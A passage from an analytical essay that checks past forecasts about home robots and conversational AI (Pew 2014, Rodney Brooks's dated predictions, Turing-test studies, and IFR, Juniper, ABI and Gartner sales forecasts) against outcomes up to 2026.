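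The survey did not provide the comparison that matters most here, which is whether home robots or conversational software would come first. Of the 13 tasks, only answering factual questions had an earlier median date than folding laundry. The researchers thought a robot would probably fold shirts at a shop assistant's speed a year and a half before software could write a good history essay, and more than four years before it could write a simple sorting program. The pattern was similar when they were asked for the chances of success within ten years. They gave laundry 55% and LEGO 57.5%, but the essay only 25%, the lowest figure for any of the 13.

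## Two other sets of expert predictions: Pew in 2014 and Rodney Brooks in 2018

The 2016 survey summarized the forecasts for each task as a median, so readers can't see what any one researcher believed or why. Two other collections from the same decade preserve the forecasters' own words. For Pew's 2014 collection, almost 1,900 people wrote about life in 2025. In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted dates for a list of events, and he has graded his predictions every January since.

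The first is Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014). Pew, an American research organisation, worked with Elon University and invited more than 12,000 people to answer questions online between November 2013 and January 2014. The invitations went to experts from earlier rounds and to mailing lists, including Pew's own and those of internet analysts. Pew calls this a canvassing rather than a survey, because people chose whether to take part and the results can't be generalised to any wider group. Many of these experts had thought a lot about the internet but did not build robots. Only 19% described themselves as research scientists and 8% as technology developers or administrators, while a third chose "other".

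Only one question had a countable answer. It asked whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025, and 48% said yes. The forecasts about homes and conversation mostly come from a bonus question about how far AI and robotics would be part of ordinary life by then. People answered it in prose, without probabilities, so their forecasts can't be given a Brier score. Pew published only a selection of the answers, so an overall hit rate would partly reflect the editors' choices. But individual statements can be checked against what had happened by the end of 2025.

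### Assistants that know their users

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, expected people to talk to computers much as the crew does in Star Trek. He thought users would expect the computers to know them and their past interactions. The computer would predict what users wanted, and they would refine and check the prediction.

He was right about memory, though only just in time. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a memory in 2024, and in April 2025 it let the program draw on a user's past conversations, at first for paying subscribers. People also work with language models much as he predicted, by refining and checking the machine's guess. But Varian also wrote that people would use their voices for day-to-day interaction with devices and data, and in 2025 they still mostly typed and tapped. Vint Cerf, also at Google, made a more modest forecast that has proved more accurate. He thought Google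 search would probably become a dialogue, and Google added a conversational mode to it in 2025.

The unnamed chief executive of a company that builds intelligent machines went much further, predicting that by 2025 the "creative class" would have a digital assistant that all but replaced administrative help. It would answer the phone, schedule appointments more accurately than any human, do the shopping, look after the home and office, and sometimes manage the owner's finances.

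That was wrong for 2025. Software could do several of these things under supervision, but few people had given one assistant control of their phone, diary and bank account. The forecast looks better in late 2026, now that language agents do long pieces of office work, so the executive was probably right about the direction but too early. Software still can't do the physical work of looking after a home, such as cleaning, although it can book a cleaner.

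### Telling a person from a program

Judith Donath, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center, predicted that by 2025 it would often be difficult, at least online, to tell whether one was talking to a person or a program. Researchers have come closer to testing this forecast than any of the others.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used a three-party version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge chats with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then says which is the person. If the two were indistinguishable, judges would pick the program half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They picked GPT-4o, the baseline, 21% of the time, about the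 same as the 23% for ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses transcripts from Jones and Bergen's work, describes 284 participants who each completed eight rounds. Their accuracy was not consistently related to their age, how often they used chatbots, or how much they said they knew about language models.

An earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), had a weaker result. Each judge talked to only one partner. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time, so on average they did notice a difference, despite the paper's title.

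Later tests by other teams gave mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran the test in Finnish, on the expectation that the language and culture would make it harder for the model. Judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and were undecided on three. The model passed because judges did no better than chance, but that is a lenient standard in such a small test. Judges would have needed about 22 correct verdicts in the 33 decided games to beat chance at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

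In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents chatted in groups, and people could still identify the machines, whose messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans' messages. Programs are also easier to detect in speech than in text. Human judges of spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right 73% of the time. The choice of model matters too, since participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found it harder to tell real online discussions from imitations by Llama 3 70B than from imitations by GPT-4o.

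Donath was right about what was possible by 2025, at least in short text chats where someone has set the program up to pass as human. It is harder to say whether people "frequently" had difficulty telling programs from humans in ordinary life, because these tests are experiments and many chatbots announce what they are. She also expected people to get used to giving machines curt commands, and then to speak the same way to human subordinates. The tests didn't measure that. Elsewhere in the canvassing, she predicted that scripted agents would do almost all customer service, but she didn't foresee that language models would make the scripts obsolete.

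### Care robots, and the people who expected little

According to Pew's summary, a number of respondents expected robotics to revolutionise care for the sick, the elderly and the disabled. Most of the statements it quotes are milder. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft expected more robotic assistance for the elderly, "because the demands are manageable and the need is increasing." David Clark of MIT also expected robots in elder care, but thought they might be devices for specially designed spaces rather than humanoids.

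Both predictions were literally right, since nursing homes in China now buy companion robots and any increase would satisfy "more". But Grudin's reason was wrong, because although the need increased, the demands were not manageable. Lifting a frail person out of bed requires a machine that can sense and control force safely while the person moves and leans on it. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, said in 2014 that robots that lift the elderly out of bed already existed. Twelve years later, Brooks knew of no robot that could lift someone out of bed or help them wash or use the toilet in a demonstration that "works again and again".

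Among the bolder forecasts about care, those that required a machine to touch people did worse. Daren Brabham of the University of Southern California predicted that pods with robot doctors, able to take blood, would meet a significant share of rural and poor people's healthcare needs by 2025. This did not happen. Gary Kreps of George Mason University predicted that "virtual human agents" would commonly give people health information and support at home. He was close, although most of the agents that arrived were plain text boxes without a human face.

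A minority expected little to change at home. A former chair of an internet standards group wrote that AI and robotics would not suddenly take over many household functions. The principal architect at a computing firm expected partial solutions, such as parking aids and automatic mowers, and thought people underestimated the convenience of cheap labour. They were right. Nilofer Merchant, an author, wrongly expected chores to take effectively no time by 2025.

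The sceptics predicted less accurately outside the home. A business school professor expected better phone trees and smarter online applications "but nothing dramatic", and said that automated cars would not come into use. Michael Glassman of Ohio State University thought people would be surprised by how limited AI was. Their doubts were right about machines but wrong about software.

JP Rangaswami, chief scientist at Salesforce, came closer than most to predicting the split between AI and robotics. He wrote that robots would remain poor substitutes for labour in many kinds of job, while the effect on knowledge workers would be "transformational". Whether that effect had been transformational was still arguable at the end of 2025, and he also expected robots to change farming and manufacturing heavily. But he distinguished between AI and robotics, even though the question invited people to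 treat them as one technology advancing at one speed.

### Why "no earlier than" is the easier forecast

Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of legless humanoid robots to factories. In January 2018 he explained how he chose the dates for his predictions. He considered something a very long way off if nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, and still a long way off if only prototypes existed. If a version was already in wide use and needed only gradual improvement, he thought it might come fairly soon, unless people didn't want it. He warned that even this method would have made him too optimistic about IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. He would have expected it to be universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 its share ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of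 traffic.

On his list, BY means "by the given date", NET means "no earlier than the given date", and NIML means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

A NET date is easier to get right than a BY date because most new things don't happen in any given year. Suppose an invention has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that ten years pass without it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so "no earlier than ten years from now" is right about 60% of the time and "by ten years from now" only 40%. If the yearly chance is 2%, the figures are 82% and 18%. If the invention turns out to be impossible, every NET date is correct and every BY date is wrong.

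All the robot entries on Brooks's list have a NET date or the label NIML. Only one, for dexterous hands, also has a BY date, 2040, so slow progress cannot make any of these entries wrong before then. His record on spaceflight suggests how more BY dates for robots might have gone. Four of his spaceflight BY dates are settled, and two failed. For example, he expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but the second, Boeing, did not do so until June 2024.

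A NET date can still be wrong. Brooks said venture capitalists would not see through the hype about deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, before 2021. In *predictions scorecard 2023 january 01*, Brooks (2023) repeats his admission that this was too pessimistic, because many had already seen through it.

NET dates are also useful when other people predict earlier ones. Brooks (2024) lists 23 industry forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive. By then, 17 of the dates had passed without the promised cars arriving. Similarly, his NET 2028 date for elder care correctly contradicted anyone in Pew's canvassing who expected a revolution by 2025.

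### The robot entries in 2026

The table shows his verdicts from January and mid-2026, and how each entry stands by its original wording.

| Entry | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's view in 2026 | By the 2018 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get around almost any American home | Lab NET 2026, products NET 2030 and NET 2035 | No lab demonstration yet | Lab date right, products open |
| Carry a parcel from the van into the house | Lab NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Called early as right | Lab date right, use almost certainly right |
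| Help the elderly physically with several tasks | NET 2028 | Called early as right | Almost certainly right |
| Dexterous hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Very slow progress | Open |
| Seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | No new comment | Open |
| Converse with long-term context and without obvious patterns | Lab NET 2023, in use 2025 | "I was too optimistic" | Arguably met |

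Steps are the main obstacle to home navigation. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, praises how Amazon's Astro robot and Matic's robot vacuum navigate a house, but neither can manage a single step. He does not count small four-legged robots because he considers them unsafe around children and useless for anything but scrambling. The 2018 entry does not contain this exclusion. The exclusion has not changed a verdict so far, but a forecaster should write down such conditions beforehand.

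In mid-2026 Brooks described the two product dates as "in real danger" because no lab had shown the ability. By his own rule, a delay can't make them wrong, since a NET date is correct if the robot comes late or never. But he evidently also thinks of them as rough arrival dates, and by that standard he was too optimistic, as he says himself. He also holds that robots need at least ten years of steady improvement after a lab demonstration to become cheap and to work 99.9% of the time. If a lab showed the ability tomorrow, an affordable product would be due in late 2036 at the earliest.

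The two robotics predictions Brooks called early, on elder care and parcel delivery, are the safest on the list and very likely to hold. Either would be wrong only if a product were deployed by the end of 2027. Brooks sees no convincing demonstration of either technology, and he says that even the food-delivery robots now on the streets need at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out, and one to stand by to take over remotely.

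Brooks reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking items from jumbled piles, while robot hands with fingers have improved very slowly. He now expects robots' dexterity to stay far below that of human hands beyond 2036, which leaves little of the date range he originally predicted.

The dog entry may be the hardest to judge when it comes due, because of the word "seems". In 2018 a reader named Tony objected that this word lets developers take short cuts, and that people could have a pet-like social experience with a robot within five years. Sony's new aibo went on sale the same month, and some owners would say he was right. Brooks's reply was mostly about dexterity, such as how dogs handle things with their paws and mouths, and didn't settle what "seems" would require.

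### Has the conversational agent arrived?

Brooks's entry on conversation has two conditions. The agent must carry long-term context, and it must not easily fall into recognisable and repeated patterns. In January 2024 he judged that ChatGPT met the condition about patterns but not the one about context, because it had no memory it could update beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he still thought so, and wrote that language models would need some form of episodic memory, and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

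By then assistants had a kind of memory. The software saves notes about the user, searches old conversations for relevant passages, and adds what it finds to the text the model reads before answering. The model does not change, and the search can miss relevant details or return outdated ones. So this falls short of what Brooks asked for in 2026, an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations." But the 2018 entry required only long-term context. An assistant that remembers in November what someone told it in March has long-term context in the ordinary sense, and such assistants were in wide use in 2025, the year Brooks predicted.

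The condition about patterns now looks like the more doubtful one. The group chats in the Turing Hotel experiment suggest that machine text still has recognisable patterns, including in its length. Five-minute tests can't settle this, because a repeated pattern may take weeks to become obvious. Jones and Bergen found that a persona can hide the patterns for a while, so the verdict depends heavily on how "easily" is read. Overall, the entry is closer to a hit than Brooks allows, though forecasters rarely mark themselves too harshly.

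### The "next big thing"

His most famous success should be treated with more caution. In 2018 he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers about it already existed. In January 2024 he said he had been right, because large language models had become the big thing in 2023 and Google's transformer paper dated from 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) accepted this without argument.

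A prediction that fixes both ends of its window is a real test, because an event with the same chance of arriving each year has at most a 25% chance of skipping the first five years and arriving in the next five. However, language models are deep learning, so it is debatable whether they are "beyond" it. Brooks's own comments from before his victory weaken his case. In January 2022 he saw two or three candidates, but noted that all of them came out of deep learning and that there was "still no completely new" big thing. In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, he pointed to "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

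The best evidence for Brooks is a reply he wrote under the original post in January 2018. A reader named Yann had objected that deep learning was not going away. Brooks answered that he had not meant it would, but that he expected a new "poster child" for the power of AI and a new hype bubble, which applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. Language models fit that description well. He wrote it years before anyone could know the outcome, so the prediction should count as correct, though he admits to some luck with the date. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and if the enthusiasm had begun earlier, it would have come before 2023, the earliest year he had allowed.

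But that prediction was about how fast fashions change in AI research. Brooks answers "No and yes" when he asks himself whether he saw language models coming. For anyone who wanted to know in 2018 whether machines would soon hold a conversation, the "no" is what matters. Brooks is less proud of his entry on the conversational agent, but it was much more useful for answering that question.

ChatGPT is also relevant to a third prediction, that the press and researchers would keep treating the Turing test as a measure of progress until at least 2022. In January 2024 Brooks declared that they had moved on. But Jones and Bergen published their two-player test of GPT-4 four months later, and other teams were still running new tests in 2026.

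### The order of the dates

The order of Brooks's predictions may be more informative than any single date. A reader named Kevin made this point to him in 2018, and Brooks agreed that the order had been part of his analysis. His list has conversational agents in labs from 2023 and in use in 2025, home navigation in labs from 2026, physical care for the elderly from 2028, and dexterous hands from 2030. By contrast, the researchers in the 2016 survey had expected a robot to fold laundry before software could write a school essay.

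As Brooks pointed out to Tony, two NET dates do not strictly commit anyone to an order, since either event could come much later than its date. But he predicted widespread conversational agents for 2025, without the NET, because Google Home and Amazon Echo speakers were already in people's houses and the software could spread quickly once it worked in a lab. It spread mainly through phones and web browsers, which people also already had.

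## Sales and adoption forecasts from market analysts

Market analysts made numerical forecasts of what people would buy, while Brooks and the surveyed researchers mostly predicted what machines would be able to do. The International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade body, counts robot sales every year and forecasts them for the next few years. Juniper Research, ABI Research and Gartner sell market studies to companies and advertise them with free press releases.

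Press releases that forecast a quantity for a given year are often easy to score when they concern robots, though the scores depend almost entirely on sales of robot vacuum cleaners. Nobody can properly score the best-known forecasts of this kind about conversational software.

### A count, a growth rate and a category

Most sales forecasts work like compound interest. The analyst counts the units sold in a recent year, chooses a yearly growth rate g, and projects the count n years ahead:

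forecast = base × (1 + g)ⁿ

For example, the federation counted 4.7 million personal and domestic robots sold in 2014. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported that the federation expected sales to grow by 27% a year until 2018. That growth would bring sales to 4.7 × 1.27⁴ = 12.2 million, close to the published forecast of 12.25 million. The federation later counted 16.3 million for 2018, so the forecast was somewhat too low, with a log ratio of ln(16.3 ÷ 12.25) = +0.29.

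Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference over four years. The same base grows to 9.7 million at 20% a year and to 15.6 million at 35%. According to Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025) in *World Robotics 2025*, the federation now sets its rates by asking manufacturers what they expect to sell over the next three years and combining their answers with its own view of the market. Manufacturers have reasons to be optimistic, and those close to bankruptcy are unlikely to disclose it in their answers.

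The base figure can be wrong too, because many manufacturers never report their sales. In 2025 the federation knew of 212 companies that made consumer robots but had data on only 54, nine of which had not sold anything yet. Müller and colleagues therefore describe the published figures as a minimum, and the "actual" sales in this section are lower than true sales by an unknown amount.

The choice of which products to count as robots can affect a market estimate more than ten years of forecast growth. ABI Research (2015) put 2015 sales of consumer robots at 33 million, while the International Federation of Robotics counted 5.4 million. ABI included drones and many toys, which made up more than half of its total. Its figure was six times the federation's, but it forecast only fivefold growth over the following ten years.

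Revenue forecasts depend on price as well as unit sales. Along with its forecast of 12.25 million robots for 2018, the federation forecast $7.3 billion in sales, or about $600 per robot. Actual sales were $3.66 billion, or about $225 per robot, which gives a log ratio of actual to forecast revenue of −0.69. The forecast was about a quarter too low for units but about double the actual revenue.

### Thirty-one million household robots

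The International Federation of Robotics' best-known forecast, *31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019* (2016), predicted total sales of 31 million household robots and 11 million entertainment robots from 2016 to 2019. The household category included machines such as vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and pool cleaners, and vacuum and floor cleaners made up 96% of its units. Sales in 2015 were 3.7 million household robots and 1.7 million entertainment robots.

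Household sales had to grow by about 32% a year to reach 31 million, much faster than their 11% growth in 2015. Robohub reported growth of 40% a year for both groups together. That rate matches the forecast in dollars but not the one in units, because annual sales that started at 5.4 million and grew by 40% a year would have totaled 54 million over the next four years, not 42 million.

These are the federation's own later counts, in millions.

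| Year | Household robots | All personal and domestic robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 2017 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| 2018 | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| 2019 | 17.5 | 23.2 |
| **Four years** | **40.5** | **54.8** |
| **Forecast** | **31** | **42** |
| **Log ratio** | **+0.27** | **+0.27** |

The 2017 row comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), and the 2016 row is calculated from the 2017 figures and their growth rates (31% and 25%). The 2018 figures come from the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019), and the 2019 total comes from the IFR (2020). The 2019 household figure is calculated from Robohub's *World Robotics 2021* (2021), which reports 18.5 million for 2020, an increase of 6%.

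The federation discourages adding up counts from different editions, and its coverage clearly changed in these years. In 2018 it reported 8.5 million robots for 2017 and warned that its survey was "far from having full coverage" of household robots. A year later it reported 16.3 million for 2018 and growth of 59%, which implies about 10.3 million for 2017. The next edition reported 23.2 million for 2019 and growth of 34%, which implies 17.3 million for 2018, again more than first reported.

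We can remove most of this effect by using growth rates instead of counts. In its recent surveys, the federation asks each company for two years of sales at once, so the growth within one edition comes from a single set of companies. If the earlier surveys worked the same way, we can start from 8.5 million in 2017 and apply growth of 59% and then 34%. This gives 13.5 million for 2018, 18.1 million for 2019 and 46.9 million for the four years. The log ratio then falls from +0.27 to +0.11, which would mean that more than half of the apparent excess over the forecast came from counting more companies. The forecast was good by either method, but closer to the total based on growth rates.

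The federation had forecast about $22 billion in sales over the four years, but its later figures add up to about $13 billion, a log ratio of −0.52. Robot prices fell much faster than the federation expected, and by 2019 a basic robot vacuum cost less than $100.

Low prices helped the unit forecasts come true, but they hurt iRobot, whose Roomba had made robot vacuums popular, as cheaper Chinese rivals took much of its market. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion, but abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European regulators opposed it. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy, with a plan to hand ownership to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its vacuums. People who invested in iRobot because of the 2016 forecast would have lost their money even though the forecast was right about household robots.

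The federation's next big forecast was too high rather than too low. In 2019, just after the year of 59% growth, it predicted that sales would grow by 35% and then by 40% a year, reaching 61.1 million robots in 2022. But household sales grew by only 6% in 2020, and the federation counted sales of 20.1 million consumer robots in 2024, up 11% from 2023. If sales in 2022 were about the same as in 2024, the log ratio of actual to forecast sales was −1.1. Even the 34.2 million that LiveNews.co.nz reports for 2025 is little more than half of the forecast.

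The federation's table also mislabels that forecast. It lists the 61.1 million as robots for household tasks, but the row starts from 16.3 million in 2018, which was the total for household and entertainment robots together. The Robot Report, a trade news site, correctly described it as a forecast for all types. Adding the table's separate row for entertainment robots would therefore count those robots twice.

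### One American home in ten

Juniper Research's *Robots to Reside in more than 1 in 10 American Households* (December 2015) predicted that over a tenth of American households would own a consumer robot by 2020, up from under 4%. Juniper expected most of these robots to do chores such as vacuuming and mowing. Its *Robot Housekeepers to Reside in More Than 1 in 10 American Households* (February 2017) repeated the forecast but counted only housekeeping robots, which made it slightly harder to meet. It also forecast worldwide sales of 48 million housekeeping robots in 2020, up from 15.7 million in 2017.

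No public count of American homes uses Juniper's definition, so its forecast that a tenth of them would have a robot by 2020 is unresolved, but it is plausible. The United States had nearly 130 million households in 2020, so a tenth is about 13 million. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 59 million household robots sold worldwide from 2016 to 2020. Juniper would be right if about 22% of those were working in American homes, with one robot in each. The United States was the Roomba's home market, which makes that share more likely.

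The sales forecast looks much worse. The federation counted 18.5 million household robots in 2020, for a log ratio of ln(18.5 ÷ 48) = −0.95. But almost all of that gap existed when Juniper published the forecast. For 2017, the federation counted 6.1 million household robots and Juniper expected 15.7 million. We can split the error into a part for the base and a part for growth:

ln(18.5 ÷ 48) = ln(6.1 ÷ 15.7) + ln(3.03 ÷ 3.06)

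The first term is −0.95 and the second is −0.01. Juniper forecast that sales would multiply by 3.06 in three years, and the federation's counts multiplied by 3.03. Some of that increase came from the federation's wider coverage, so real growth was probably slower than Juniper expected, but the growth rate was still the most accurate part of the forecast. Juniper either counted many machines that the federation missed or badly overestimated the market at the time. The press release doesn't define the category precisely enough to tell which.

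### Drones in the robot total

ABI predicted that worldwide sales of consumer robots would rise from 33 million in 2015 to 165 million in 2025, and revenue from $3.5 billion to $17 billion. The predicted growth of about 17% a year was modest by the standards of the time. The federation's count grew faster, from 5.4 million to 34.2 million, although its coverage changed.

The log ratio of the federation's 34.2 million to ABI's 165 million is −1.57, but the two organizations count different things. ABI expected drones, including toy drones, to make up more than half of all consumer robots sold by 2021. The federation generally leaves drones out, and few simple toys fit its current categories. The true log ratio on ABI's definition must therefore be higher than −1.57.

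The forecast of 165 million still seems very unlikely to have been right. For that to be right, people would have had to buy about 131 million drones, toys and other uncounted robots in 2025, or one for every 63 people on Earth. The revenue forecast can't be compared with an outcome because the federation's release for 2025 gives only the number of consumer robots sold.

ABI deserves some credit for disclosing what its total included. Its headline was about consumer robotics hitting $17 billion, and it gave names such as Jibo as examples, but anyone who read the whole press release could see that the forecast was mainly about drones and toys.

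### What the totals say about social robots

The federation's totals can't be used to test a forecast about robots like Jibo, because sales of social robots barely affect them. Of the 16.3 million robots that the federation counted in 2018, 11.6 million cleaned floors. If buyers had bought a million more social robots between 2016 and 2019, the federation's four-year total would have risen from 54.8 to 55.8 million, and the log ratio of its forecast from +0.27 to +0.28. The log ratio would also have hardly changed if no one had bought a social robot.

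The federation's entertainment category is a poor measure of social robot sales, although the chairman of its service robot group said in a 2018 press release that people increasingly referred to "edutainment" robots as social robots. Toy and hobby robots made up 70% of the category in 2015, and it also included remote-controlled machines. Sales for 2016 to 2019 were between 13 and 16 million units, depending on the edition, which beat the forecast of 11 million, but most of those units were probably toys.

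The federation had forecast $9 billion in sales for its 11 million entertainment robots, or over $800 each. That is close to the price of Jibo and about twice what the federation's forecast implied for a household robot. Subtracting the federation's household figures from its totals gives an average price of only about $200 for entertainment robots in 2017. People bought more of them than forecast, but at much lower prices. This is weak evidence because the figures are rounded, but it is the closest that the federation's sales figures from the 2010s come to a test of social robots.

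The International Federation of Robotics changed its categories in 2021. Its *World Robotics 2021* (2021) explains that technical progress had made the old ones ambiguous, and introduces a group for "social interaction, education". The federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2021* (2021) also mentions a "major clean-up" of the list of suppliers. The federation counted 4.1 million entertainment robots in 2018, but in 2024 it counted only about 600,000 robots of all kinds that did not do domestic tasks. Many of the toys had dropped out of the statistics, so the lower figure does not show that demand collapsed.

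A separate forecast for robots that help elderly and disabled people put sales at 37,500 units and $97 million for 2016 to 2019. The revenue figure was far too low. The federation reported sales of $91 million in 2019 alone, up 17%, so 2018 and 2019 together brought in about $169 million, and the log ratio for the whole period is at least +0.55. Yet in 2024 the federation registered only 536 robots for care at home, compared with 4,700 assistive robots in 2015. The drop probably has more to do with who answered the survey and what it counted than with demand. The current category consists largely of robotic wheelchairs, walkers and arms that help people eat, rather than companions.

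Juniper was the only one of these analysts to make a clear, separate forecast about social robots. Its 2017 press release called them "little more than expensive smart home speakers" and said many cost more than five times as much as Amazon's device. It named Jibo, Kuri and Pepper, and expected consumer demand to stay limited until 2021. This was a good call, made nine months before TIME put Jibo on its cover and while Juniper was selling a report on consumer robots.

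But Juniper was only half right, because it also expected social robots to gain traction from 2021. The federation reported extra demand during the pandemic, such as from nursing homes whose residents could not have visitors, but gave no unit figures. By 2024, consumer robots for uses other than domestic tasks still made up only 3% of the total. The recent growth in China came about five years after Juniper's date, though "traction" is vague enough that Juniper could perhaps count it.

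In 2015 Juniper wrote, correctly, that robots such as Pepper needed to be smarter and more aware of context. It thought new kinds of chip, such as IBM's brain-inspired TrueNorth, would probably become important for this. In 2017 it hoped for progress from software that recognises and responds to emotions. The big improvement in conversation came instead from language models running on graphics chips in data centres, which people could use without buying a robot.

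ABI's forecast for "personal robots", its name for machines like Jibo, was more optimistic. It expected unit sales to stay fairly small but revenue to overtake that of toy robots by 2025. ABI's press release gives no figure for either, so we can't calculate a log ratio for this forecast. If all of the roughly 600,000 robots sold for non-domestic tasks in 2024 had been personal robots at Jibo's price of $899, they would have brought in about $540 million. Actual revenue from personal robots must have been well below that.

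### Gartner's forecasts about conversation

Gartner's most famous prediction about talking machines dates from October 2016. According to TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you’ll talk more to machines than a spouse*, it was that the average person would, by 2020, be having "more conversations with bots than with their spouse". (Many later articles changed the wording, which a later section describes.)

Nobody can resolve Gartner's forecast that, by 2020, the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse. Gartner did not say whether asking a speaker for the weather is a conversation, or whether "the average person" includes people without internet access or unmarried people, who would need only one chat with a bot a year to qualify. Nobody counts how often married couples talk, either. If the forecast means that a typical married adult would talk more with software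 than with their spouse, it was surely false in 2020, when voice assistants mostly handled one request at a time. It is probably still false in 2026, because ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are a small minority of the world's people, and many of them use it for work.

Gartner predicted that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen by 2020. To make the forecast testable, Gartner would have had to define a browsing session without a browser, but the figure was far too high on any ordinary meaning of the term.

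In December 2016, Gartner (2016) predicted that 20% of all interactions with smartphones would go through virtual personal assistants by 2019, but it did not define an interaction. For someone who picks up the phone 50 times a day and taps the screen 40 times each time, 20% would mean ten requests to an assistant a day if an interaction is a whole session, and 400 if it is a tap. Gartner also used a broad definition of an assistant. It wrote that voice was not the only way to use one, and its examples included ordering a car inside Facebook Messenger and paying bills in China's WeChat. Under that definition, the forecast might already have been true in China when Gartner made it.

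The survey behind the forecast is also hard to interpret. Gartner reported that 42% of American respondents and 32% of British ones had used an assistant on their phones in the previous three months. It also reported that 54% of respondents in the two countries had used Siri in the same period, which is impossible unless that figure covers only people who had used an assistant. Gartner put daily use at just over 37%, which is almost the average of 42% and 32%, so either nearly everyone who had used an assistant in those three months used one every day, or the figure was mislabeled.

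Even if the 37% figure for daily users is right, the forecast looks unlikely. For assistants to handle 20% of all phone interactions, those users would have had to use an assistant for more than half of everything they did on their phones. If the share of daily users had risen to 60% by 2019, they would still have needed to use one for a third. The forecast was almost certainly wrong, but it can't be scored without a definition.

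The same press release predicted that "zero-touch" interfaces would be available on 2 billion devices by 2020. This was probably right, since a phone with Siri would count even if its owner never used Siri.

Gartner (2018) expected 25% of customer-service operations to use chatbots or virtual customer assistants by 2020, up from less than 2% in 2017. In the same release, a Gartner vice president said that more than half of organisations had already invested in virtual assistants for customer service. The two statements are compatible, because "invested" could mean paying for a trial, while the forecast required companies to "integrate" the technology "across engagement channels". If a trial counts as integration, the forecast had come true before Gartner published it, but under a stricter standard, use had to multiply by more than 12 in three years. No public count applies the stricter standard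 to both 2017 and 2020, so the forecast is unresolved.

Gartner also predicted in 2016 that a fifth of major brands would abandon their mobile apps by 2019, partly because customers would move to other ways of reaching companies. In 2018 it repeated the prediction with the same date but without the word "major". The prediction would have been simple to check if Gartner had listed a hundred brands by name. The 2016 list did include a forecast that others could check, that a business based on blockchain would be worth $10 billion by 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was worth several times that when it went public in 2021.

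The first section requires that a forecast can be checked by 2026, which excludes Gartner's three main forecasts about conversation. Excluding them favors Gartner's record, because they would probably look worse with clear definitions, except perhaps the one about customer service.

### Scores

The table sets the main forecasts beside the best available outcomes.

| Forecast | Outcome | Log ratio or verdict |
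|---|---|---|
| Federation, 2015: 12.25 million personal and domestic robots in 2018 | 16.3 million | +0.29 |
| Federation, 2015: $7.3 billion from those robots | $3.66 billion | −0.69 |
| Federation, 2016: 31 million household robots in 2016–2019 | About 40.5 million | +0.27, partly from wider coverage |
| Federation, 2016: 11 million entertainment robots in 2016–2019 | 13 to 16 million, probably mostly toys | +0.2 to +0.4 |
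| Federation, 2016: $22 billion from both groups | About $13 billion | −0.52 |
| Federation, 2019: 61.1 million personal and domestic robots in 2022 | 20.1 million in 2024 | About −1.1 |
| Juniper, 2015 and 2017: a robot in over a tenth of American homes by 2020 | No comparable count | Unresolved, plausible |
| Juniper, 2017: 48 million housekeeping robots in 2020 | 18.5 million | −0.95, nearly all from the base |
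| Juniper, 2017: social robots gain no traction until 2021 | Little sign of it even by 2024 | Right to be sceptical, too early on the date |
| ABI, 2015: 165 million consumer robots in 2025, including drones | 34.2 million, without drones | No lower than −1.57, almost certainly far too high |
| ABI, 2015: $17 billion in 2025 | No comparable figure | Unresolved |
| Gartner, 2016: more conversations with bots than with a spouse by 2020 | Nobody counts either | Unresolvable, false in the ordinary sense |
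| Gartner, 2016: 20% of smartphone interactions through assistants by 2019 | "Interaction" undefined | Unresolvable, almost certainly false |
| Gartner, 2018: chatbots or assistants in 25% of customer-service operations by 2020 | No count by the same standard | Unresolved |

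## What the makers of home robots promised and delivered

A company that takes orders for a new robot is forecasting what the robot will do, what it will cost, when it will arrive and how many people will buy it. The company knows more than a market analyst about how development is going, but it also needs to attract deposits and investment.

The first three parts are fairly easy to grade. We can compare the advertised functions with those of the robot that buyers received, take the log ratio of the actual price to the promised one, and calculate a slippage factor for the date. The fourth part is harder because robot startups rarely published a sales target. The best substitute is often the number of robots a company would have had to sell to justify its spending.

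### Jibo

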